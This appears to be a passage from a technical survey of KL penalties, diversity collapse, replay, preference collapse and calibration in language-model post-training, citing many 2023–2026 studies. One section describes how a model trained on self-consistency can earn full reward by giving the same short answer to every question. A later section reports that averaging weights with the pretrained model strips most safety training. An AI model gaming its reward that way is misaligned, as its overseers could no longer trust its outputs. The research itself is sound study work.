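On PantryPlan, the model trained without a penalty lost nearly all of its diversity. The starting model had a diversity of 0.91, and the penalised model kept it while reaching a higher pass@8 than the model without a penalty. Lowering the learning rate was a poor substitute for the penalty. The best low learning rate that the researchers found without a penalty gave a pass@8 of 0.600 and a diversity of only 0.077, although they chose it for accuracy, not diversity.

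The results also show that training falls short of the penalised optimum. All correct answers earn the same reward, so the formula for the optimum predicts the same diversity among them at every positive $\beta$. But diversity rose as the penalty got stronger, averaged over the three tasks where the starting model's diversity was measurable. The penalty preserved diversity by holding back training, an effect the formula does not include.

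### What keeping the penalty fails to save

A penalty can preserve only the variety that the reference policy already has, and it also preserves that policy's mistakes. On MathIR, the strong penalty cut pass@8 to less than half its value without a penalty, but raised diversity only to 0.10.

The formula for the best penalised policy may explain why the two tasks differ. With $\beta=0.3$, the penalty lets training multiply the odds of a correct answer by at most $e^{1/0.3}$, or about 28. The success rate on a problem can therefore rise from 10% in the starting model to 76%, but from 0.1% to only 2.7%. A PantryPlan answer is six binary digits, one for each ingredient, so a weak model can find valid answers by guessing, whereas an algebra problem needs a sequence of correct steps.

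D'Aliberti and colleagues found a third pattern on graph colouring, where no value of $\beta$ gave as good a combination of diversity and accuracy as replay. On Python, as on PantryPlan, the reference model's responses were varied enough for the penalty to do better than replay. Averaged over the three tasks where starting diversity could be measured, a penalty strong enough to match replay's diversity gave lower accuracy than replay.

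*Tandem Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) also reports a drawback to a strong penalty. A penalty of 0.1 lowered the model's accuracy by more than five percentage points compared with ordinary GRPO, while a penalty of 0.001 left it intact. The experiment did not measure diversity.

Replay stores one correct example of each solution the model finds, up to 16 per prompt. Throughout training, the model is regularly retrained on all of a prompt's stored examples with equal weight, so a solution it found once counts as much as one it found a hundred times. Apart from an adjustment for length, this is the same as adding a forward KL penalty whose reference is an even mixture of the stored solutions. In shrinkage terms, replay moves the target from the starting model to answers that a checker has confirmed.

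Adding replay to training without a penalty raised Qwen2.5-0.5B's pass@8 by an average of 0.34 across the five tasks, and its diversity by 0.29 on the tasks where diversity could be measured. Weighting the replayed solutions equally was important for diversity. When they were instead weighted by how often the model had found them, the model found about 0.3 fewer extra solutions per prompt in eight attempts, with no clear change in accuracy.

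The extra variety had a practical use. The researchers took eight answers to a problem and then ruled out one option, such as an ingredient or a colour. Models trained with replay were more likely to have an answer that still worked.

Replay can't store a solution that the model never finds, and it needs a reliable way to tell solutions apart, which doesn't exist for essays or conversations. It also adds computation. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter model, with one run per task, replay greatly improved accuracy on algebra and graph colouring but made little difference on PantryPlan.

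The penalty also does little to keep short final answers diverse. *Don't Peek at the Answer* (2026) studies training without answer keys, in which a model is rewarded when its final answer agrees with the majority of its own attempts. The model can earn the full reward by giving the same short answer to every question. If the reference policy gives that answer with a probability of 0.01 after any line of reasoning, always giving it adds 4.6 to the KL divergence, however long the reasoning is. With $\beta=0.001$, this adds less than 0.005 to the penalty, compared with a reward of 1. Making the reasoning uniform would incur a much larger penalty, because the divergence accumulates over every token. The paper removes both the reward's gradient and the penalty from the final answer, so that the model can improve agreement only by changing how it reasons.

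### Would another divergence do better?

Reinforcement learning often raises pass@1, the chance of success in a single attempt, but lowers pass@$k$, the chance of at least one success in $k$ attempts, when $k$ is large. Suppose one model always solves half of a set of problems and never solves the rest, while another solves each problem half of the time. Both have a pass@1 of 50%, but pass@8 is 50% for the first and 99.6% for the second. When D'Aliberti and colleagues trained without a penalty, pass@32 on the AMC23 competition problems fell from 0.875 to 0.767, and replay brought it back to 0.850.

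Pass@$k$ does not measure the diversity of correct solutions, since a model that solves every problem the same way each time has a perfect pass@8.

Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Choice of Divergence* that research on the decline in pass@$k$ has focused too much on reverse KL. They replace it with forward KL or the Jensen–Shannon divergence, a symmetric measure that compares each policy with the average of the two. They estimate these divergences on responses sampled from the starting model, and report that both pass@1 and pass@$k$ improve on mathematics and database queries.

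Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Mode Collapse*, also blame reverse KL, which they say reinforces the first high-reward solution the model finds. The argument of GX-Chen and colleagues counts against this explanation. When correct answers earn equal rewards, their probabilities have the same ratios at the optimum under either a forward or a reverse penalty, and a sufficiently flexible model could reach either optimum.

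These accounts may be compatible, because using the starting model's responses to estimate the divergence changes the course of training as well as its target. The gradient of forward KL trains the model to keep giving the responses it gave at the start, including those it no longer produces by itself. This is much like replay, except that the examples come from the starting model and some may be wrong. The gain could therefore come from training on the starting model's responses, and the direction of the divergence may matter mainly because forward KL can use them.

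However, changing the divergence doesn't always prevent collapse. In *All Work and No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy*, Huang, Xu and Li (2026) trained Qwen and Phi models on mathematics with five methods, including GRPO with a KL penalty and GRPO with a Jensen–Shannon penalty. In every case, accuracy on 2026 AIME problems rose and later dropped abruptly. They attribute the drop to the models losing all but one strategy for solving problems, and prove that neither penalty can prevent this if one strategy's reward is far enough above the others' relative to $\beta$.

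The proof treats a strategy as a single choice with a fixed reward. Suppose one method of solving a problem succeeds 95% of the time and another 90%, and the reference model uses them equally often. With $\beta=0.01$, a policy that can only choose between the two methods will favour the better one by $e^5$, or about 148 to 1. A policy that could pick out the correct responses within each method would favour it by only 95 to 90. Real models probably fall in between, since they can't always tell at the start whether a line of reasoning will succeed.

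Their own method, Mesh Learning, prompts the model to try several strategies on each problem and stops any one of them from improving much faster than the rest. It remained stable in these tests, and its accuracy was up to 13.4 percentage points higher than that of the other methods.

### Minority preferences

With preference data, losing diversity can also mean losing the views of a minority. Suppose 73% of people prefer response A to response B, and the reference model gives the two equal probability. At $\beta=1$ the policy gives B 27% of the time, matching people's preferences, but at $\beta=0.1$ it gives B only about once in 22,000 responses, even though the reward model correctly reflects the preferences. Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024), in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, call this preference collapse and attribute it to the KL penalty.

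An uneven reference model can also make B, the response the minority prefers, rare even when the penalty isn't weak. If the reference already leans toward A, the majority's preference counts twice in the policy. A reference that favours B would instead give the minority more than its share.

Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with an entropy bonus, adding $-\log\pi(y)$ to the reward of each response. The best policy then gives A 73% of the time and B 27%, whatever the starting model preferred. An entropy bonus has the same effect as a KL penalty with a uniform reference, which would favour gibberish, so they also propose a version for natural language that applies preference matching only to plausible text.

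The remedy is appropriate for disagreements of taste, such as those about the tone of a poem. But if 27% of labellers chose B because they missed a factual error, matching their preferences would make the model repeat that error in 27% of its responses. A developer can't tell from the comparisons alone which kind of disagreement they contain, and so has to decide where a minority preference should get a share of the responses.

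## Calibration, and averaging weights with the starting model

A model that always gives the same answer to a question puts all its probability on that answer, which is reasonable only if the answer is always right. A model is calibrated if its probabilities match its accuracy. For example, answers it gives with 70% probability are right 70% of the time.

### Expected calibration error

The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). For each test question, researchers record the model's top answer and the probability of that answer, which they call the model's confidence. They sort the questions into bins by confidence, usually ten, and compare the average confidence in each bin with the accuracy. If bin $b$ holds $n_b$ of the $N$ questions,

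$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_b\frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\text{accuracy}_b-\text{confidence}_b\big|.$$

Suppose a model answers ten questions with 90% confidence and gets seven right, then answers another ten with 60% confidence and gets eight right. Confidence and accuracy differ by 0.2 in each bin, so the ECE is 0.2, even though average confidence and overall accuracy are both 75%.

A low ECE doesn't make a model useful. Xiao, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Restoring Calibration for Aligned Large Language Models*, point out that a model can get an ECE of zero by giving each of four options a probability of 25%, even though it will be right only a quarter of the time.

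On multiple-choice questions, confidence is the probability of the chosen option relative to the other options. For open questions, Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, sampled 50 responses, grouped them by meaning and took the share in the largest group as the model's confidence. By this measure, a model automatically becomes more confident when its outputs become less diverse.

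### Log-loss and reward

Pretraining minimises log-loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gave to the text that came next. Suppose a kind of question has two possible answers, and the one that looks better is right 70% of the time. The average loss is lowest, at 0.611, when the model gives that answer a probability of 0.7. Raising the probability to 0.9 increases the average loss to 0.765, because the loss is much higher in the 30% of cases where that answer is wrong.

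Nakkiran and colleagues prove a general version of this. A model is perfectly calibrated if and only if no rule for adjusting the probability of its top answer based on its confidence can improve its log-loss. One such rule lowers the probability to 60% whenever it is 70%. They argue, without a full proof, that pretraining should find such improvements when they are easy to learn. Learning them requires the model to predict, before it starts writing, how likely it is to reach each answer.

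Expected reward is highest when the model always gives the answer more likely to be right. Suppose a right answer earns 1 and a wrong one 0, and the two possible answers have a 70% and a 30% chance of being right. Giving the likelier answer with probability $p$ then earns $0.7p+0.3(1-p)$ on average, which is highest at $p=1$. A KL penalty moves the optimum back toward the reference policy. If the reference is calibrated, it gives the likelier answer 70% of the time, and the log-odds of that answer under the best penalised policy are $\log(0.7/0.3)+0.4/\beta$.

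| Penalty strength $\beta$ | Probability of the better-looking answer | Calibration error | Chance that a sampled response is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 0.70 | 0 | 58% |
| 10 | 0.71 | 0.01 | 58% |
| 1 | 0.78 | 0.08 | 61% |
| 0.1 | 0.99 | 0.29 | 70% |
| 0 | 1.00 | 0.30 | 70% |

The penalty slows the loss of calibration but doesn't prevent it at any finite strength. The model becomes overconfident because it chooses the best answer more reliably, which raises the expected reward. This isn't reward hacking, since the reward in this example contains no error.

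If an overconfident reference model gives the same answer 90% of the time, the best policy at $\beta=1$ gives it 93% of the time, whereas more training on log-loss would lower that rate toward 70%.

*Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* (2026) suggests that an entropy bonus might limit overconfidence. With two possible answers and a bonus of weight 0.5, the best policy assigns a probability of 69% to an answer that is right 70% of the time, and 83% to one that is right 90% of the time. These probabilities are close to calibrated, but only because the weight happens to suit rewards of 0 and 1. Halving the weight raises them to 83% and 96%.

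### Before and after post-training

OpenAI reported in 2023 that GPT-4 became less well calibrated during post-training, the training that follows pretraining. Nakkiran and colleagues have since run more than 650 tests on models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. Pretrained models that answered directly, in a word or a sentence, were nearly always well calibrated regardless of size, while post-trained models were often overconfident. Pretrained models that reasoned step by step about mathematics were underconfident, because the most common answer was nearly always right even though many samples gave a different answer.

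They also found that the pretrained Mistral-7B and a version with supervised fine-tuning were fairly well calibrated, but a version that also went through DPO was significantly worse. The reference policy in DPO's loss was therefore not enough to preserve calibration.

Reinforcement learning with checkable rewards has a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), training Qwen3-8B on mathematics with GRPO raised its average confidence on 2024 AIME problems from about 0.88 to above 0.98, including on problems it got wrong. *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs* (2026) found that GRPO models were about 3% more accurate than supervised fine-tuned models but remained extremely overconfident. Supervised fine-tuning reduced ECE to about 0.07 on common-sense questions and 0.04 on content moderation.

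The training loss affects calibration even when the data are the same. Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, trained Qwen3-4B on seven tasks with supervised fine-tuning, GRPO or DPO. The model had already been through reinforcement learning and had an average ECE of 0.163. Supervised fine-tuning reduced this to 0.034, while GRPO and DPO made the model's confidence less reliable.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment*, found almost the opposite. They fine-tuned LLaMA-7B on instructions with responses written by a GPT model, and its calibration generally got worse with each pass through the data. Reinforcement learning from ranked responses then did not make it significantly worse. The results probably differ because Xie and colleagues trained on the same kinds of question they tested, while Zhu and colleagues made several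 passes over a narrow set of synthetic responses. Log-loss favours calibration only on the kind of text that the model is learning to predict. Zhu and colleagues also found that more varied, human-written data harmed calibration less, and that LoRA limited the harm. They used LoRA for the reinforcement learning too, which may be why calibration changed so little at that stage.

Most of these experiments compare models before and after a stage of training, or compare different losses. They don't compare otherwise identical runs with and without a KL penalty, so they can't show how much calibration the penalty preserves.

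### Varying β, or dropping the reference

Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing the penalty itself in *Beyond Reverse KL*. They trained Pythia 2.8B on human comparisons with DPO at $\beta=0.1$, 0.3 and 0.9, and with variants of DPO that replace reverse KL with other divergences. ECE rose as training continued, but it rose less with a larger $\beta$.

This result covers a narrow kind of calibration. The researchers treated each pair of responses as a question with two answers and measured whether the model's confidence matched how often it picked the response that people preferred. A model that is well calibrated about preferences could still be badly calibrated about facts. The researchers also did no run without a reference model. In DPO, a smaller $\beta$ lets the policy move further in the same number of steps.

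Wang and colleagues also prove that one policy's ECE can exceed another's by at most $2\sqrt{2\,\mathrm{KL}}$, averaged over prompts. In the 70% example, the best policy at $\beta=1$ has a divergence of 0.015 from the reference, so its ECE can be at most 0.35 higher. The actual increase is 0.08. At $\beta=0.1$ the divergence is 0.32 and the bound is 1.6, which is uninformative because ECE can't exceed 1. The bound depends only on the divergence between the policies, so stopping early at the same divergence would give the same guarantee as a penalty.

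*The Alignment Paradox* compares SimPO, which trains without a reference model, with DPO on Mistral-7B-Instruct. SimPO was the most overconfident method tested, with an ECE of 0.390 and an accuracy of 45.4%, compared with 47.1% for DPO. The paper's own version of DPO, which limits how far apart training can push the two responses, had an accuracy of 47.7% and an ECE of 0.361. That is only 0.03 lower than SimPO's ECE, so most of the calibration error remained. The paper attributes SimPO's result to the missing reference, but SimPO also differs from DPO in its margin and length normalisation.

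### Averaging the weights

A developer can also pull a model back after training has finished. Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025), in *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, took pretrained models and their publicly released post-trained versions and averaged the two sets of weights:

$$\theta_\lambda=\theta_{\text{pre}}+\lambda\,(\theta_{\text{post}}-\theta_{\text{pre}}).$$

The averaged model is the pretrained model at $\lambda=0$ and the post-trained one at $\lambda=1$. Calculating it requires no training or GPUs. The paper's main results use a variant that follows an arc between the two sets of weights, but a straight line gave nearly the same results.

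The table shows accuracy in percent and ECE on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions with up to ten options each.

| Model | Pretrained: accuracy | Pretrained: ECE | Post-trained: accuracy | Post-trained: ECE | Average ($\lambda=0.5$): accuracy | Average ($\lambda=0.5$): ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 27.9 | 0.02 | 29.8 | 0.64 | 30.6 | 0.27 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 42.4 | 0.02 | 39.8 | 0.53 | 44.1 | 0.27 |
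| Gemma-3-27B | 49.4 | 0.04 | 47.8 | 0.48 | 51.9 | 0.22 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 28.7 | 0.06 | 28.1 | 0.33 | 29.0 | 0.11 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 32.1 | 0.04 | 32.8 | 0.47 | 36.4 | 0.12 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.6 | 0.06 | 43.1 | 0.45 | 45.5 | 0.15 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 32.7 | 0.06 | 37.7 | 0.19 | 36.5 | 0.05 |

Post-training made calibration much worse in every model, while accuracy rose in some and fell in others. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the average confidence of the Gemma models rose from around 40% to over 90% with little change in accuracy.

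Averaging at $\lambda=0.5$ cut the ECE by at least half in every case. For six of the seven models, the averaged model was also more accurate than either model that went into it. On BBH, a collection of reasoning tasks, this happened in only two of the seven cases.

Averaging also helped with diversity. On NoveltyBench, which tests for varied responses to open-ended prompts, some averages of the Gemma-3-12B models gave useful responses that were more varied than the post-trained model's. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of people's answers to surveys and experiments, the best average scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the pretrained model and 18.2 for the post-trained one. Averaging doesn't require changing any rewards, but it can only recover variety that the pretrained model had.

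### Shrinkage with an explicit factor

Averaging the weights follows the shrinkage formula $t+c(z-t)$, where the target $t$ is the pretrained weights, the measurement $z$ is the post-trained weights and the factor $c$ is $\lambda$. Every weight gets the same factor, as in James–Stein, but the method doesn't estimate that factor from the data. Hu and colleagues tried nine values of $\lambda$ and compared the results.

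Averaging can also act like a stronger KL penalty. Suppose the post-trained model is the best penalised policy, proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{r/\beta}$, and its log-probabilities change linearly with its weights. The averaged model is then proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\lambda r/\beta}$, the best policy under a penalty of strength $\beta/\lambda$. Averaging at $\lambda=0.5$ would have the same effect as doubling the penalty. In the 70% example with $\beta=0.1$, this would lower the probability of the better-looking answer from 99% to 95%. Real networks are not linear in this way. Also, a KL penalty usually pulls toward the model after supervised fine-tuning, whereas Hu and colleagues averaged with the pretrained model.

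Shrinkage theory can explain why averaged weights would perform better than either the starting weights or the post-trained ones, just as the best mixture of an old and a new estimate beat both in the earlier example. If part of the change from post-training is noise from a limited dataset, moving the weights halfway back to the starting model removes half of that noise and keeps half of the useful change.

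But the gain does not prove that this happened. If a developer repeated post-training on fresh data many times from the same pretrained model, averaging at $\lambda=0.5$ would cut the variance of the weights across runs to a quarter, because the pretrained weights stay the same. Each of Hu and colleagues' comparisons uses a single post-trained model, so they don't show whether that variance was causing wrong answers. Post-training might instead damage some knowledge in the same way every time, which would be bias, and averaging with the pretrained weights could restore that knowledge. The two models might also have complementary skills.

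Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which post-training leaves the model in a narrow region of low loss and averaging moves it back toward a broader one. They say they have no formal theory of why averages outperform both models.

They also tried values of $\lambda$ above 1, which push the model further in the direction of post-training. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on MMLU-Pro fell from 39.8% at $\lambda=1$ to 32.5% at 1.4 and 11.6% at 2, which is close to random guessing. Its ECE rose from 0.53 to 0.67.

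### What averaging costs

Shrinking with a single factor also weakens skills for which the pretrained model is a poor target. At $\lambda=0.5$, Gemma-3-12B's score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, fell from 77.1% to 47.5%. Its accuracy on the hardest problems in the MATH dataset fell from 55.8% to 43.0%. The pretrained model scored below 20% on both tests, so averaging removed part of the gains from post-training.

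Smaller steps reduce performance less for some models than for others. At $\lambda=0.9$, Gemma-3-27B's ECE on MMLU-Pro fell from 0.48 to 0.34, its MATH score did not change, and its IFEval score fell by only three points. For Llama-3.1-8B, the same step cut ECE from 0.19 to 0.06 without reducing accuracy on MMLU-Pro, but its IFEval score fell from 73.0% to 39.2%.

Safety training was even easier to undo. The table shows scores on ToxiGen, a test involving toxic language, where higher is safer.

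| Model | Post-trained | $\lambda=0.9$ | $\lambda=0.5$ | Pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 86.4 | 58.2 | 43.3 | 43.2 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 82.8 | 58.1 | 58.5 | 60.3 |

Moving a tenth of the way back toward the starting model removed about two thirds of Gemma's safety gain and all of Qwen's. Scores on WMDP, where higher means more hazardous knowledge, changed little, though most of the averaged models scored slightly higher than both original models.

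Hu and colleagues argue that averaging adds no new risk, because anyone can already download the pretrained model, and that no averaged model was less safe than the pretrained one. Their figures don't quite support the second claim, since every Qwen average scored slightly below the pretrained model on ToxiGen. The comparison is also of little use to a developer who was planning to release the post-trained model, because averaging at $\lambda=0.5$ would improve calibration but make the product much less safe.

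### Restoring calibration with new data

A developer can train further on questions with known answers instead of moving back toward the starting model. Xiao and colleagues call this calibration-aware fine-tuning. They think preference collapse carries over to multiple-choice questions, so the model strongly favours one option whether or not it is right. Their basic method applies log-loss to the correct option on 3,000 questions about general knowledge, medicine and elementary science.

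They compared it with temperature scaling, which divides all the logits by one number chosen using separate questions. This shrinks the probabilities toward equality but never changes which answer is most probable, so it can't affect accuracy. The table gives ECE on 2,000 new questions from the same sources, and accuracy in percent.

| Model | ECE, original | ECE, temperature scaling | ECE, fine-tuned | Accuracy, original | Accuracy, fine-tuned |
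|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B-Tulu | 0.195 | 0.113 | 0.024 | 62.3 | 64.1 |
| Vicuna-7B | 0.142 | 0.060 | 0.038 | 43.4 | 44.8 |
| Olmo 2 7B | 0.156 | 0.067 | 0.054 | 62.1 | 66.1 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.201 | 0.080 | 0.065 | 63.3 | 65.1 |

Calibration also improved on ARC-Challenge, a set of science questions not used in training, and the models' win rates on general instructions changed little overall. The models therefore kept most of what they had learned from preferences, although Xiao and colleagues did not test safety.

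A second version trains the model to predict the text of the questions as well as the answers, and adds a term that penalises calibration error. Accuracy on the sources it trained on rose by 17 to 23 points, and ECE was between 0.05 and 0.10. On ARC-Challenge, this version was about as accurate as the basic one, so most of the extra accuracy was specific to those sources. Xiao and colleagues explain the higher ECE with a threshold, the highest accuracy a model can reach while staying perfectly calibrated. Below the threshold, a developer can restore calibration without losing accuracy, but above it some calibration error is unavoidable. They don't know how to find the threshold for a given model.

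Xie and colleagues also used log-loss to repair a model after reinforcement learning, and found that accuracy depended on where the training solutions came from. When they trained Qwen3-4B on the solutions supplied with a set of school mathematics problems, its accuracy fell from 92.5% to 83.1%. Training on the model's own correct solutions instead raised accuracy to 94.6%.

Both repairs come after the damage, whereas *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning* proposes a limit during training. The policy's ECE could exceed the reference policy's by no more than a fixed amount. The policy could then move as far from the reference as the reward justified, as long as its confidence stayed accurate. The developer would have to test each checkpoint on questions with known answers, and the limit would protect calibration only on questions like those.
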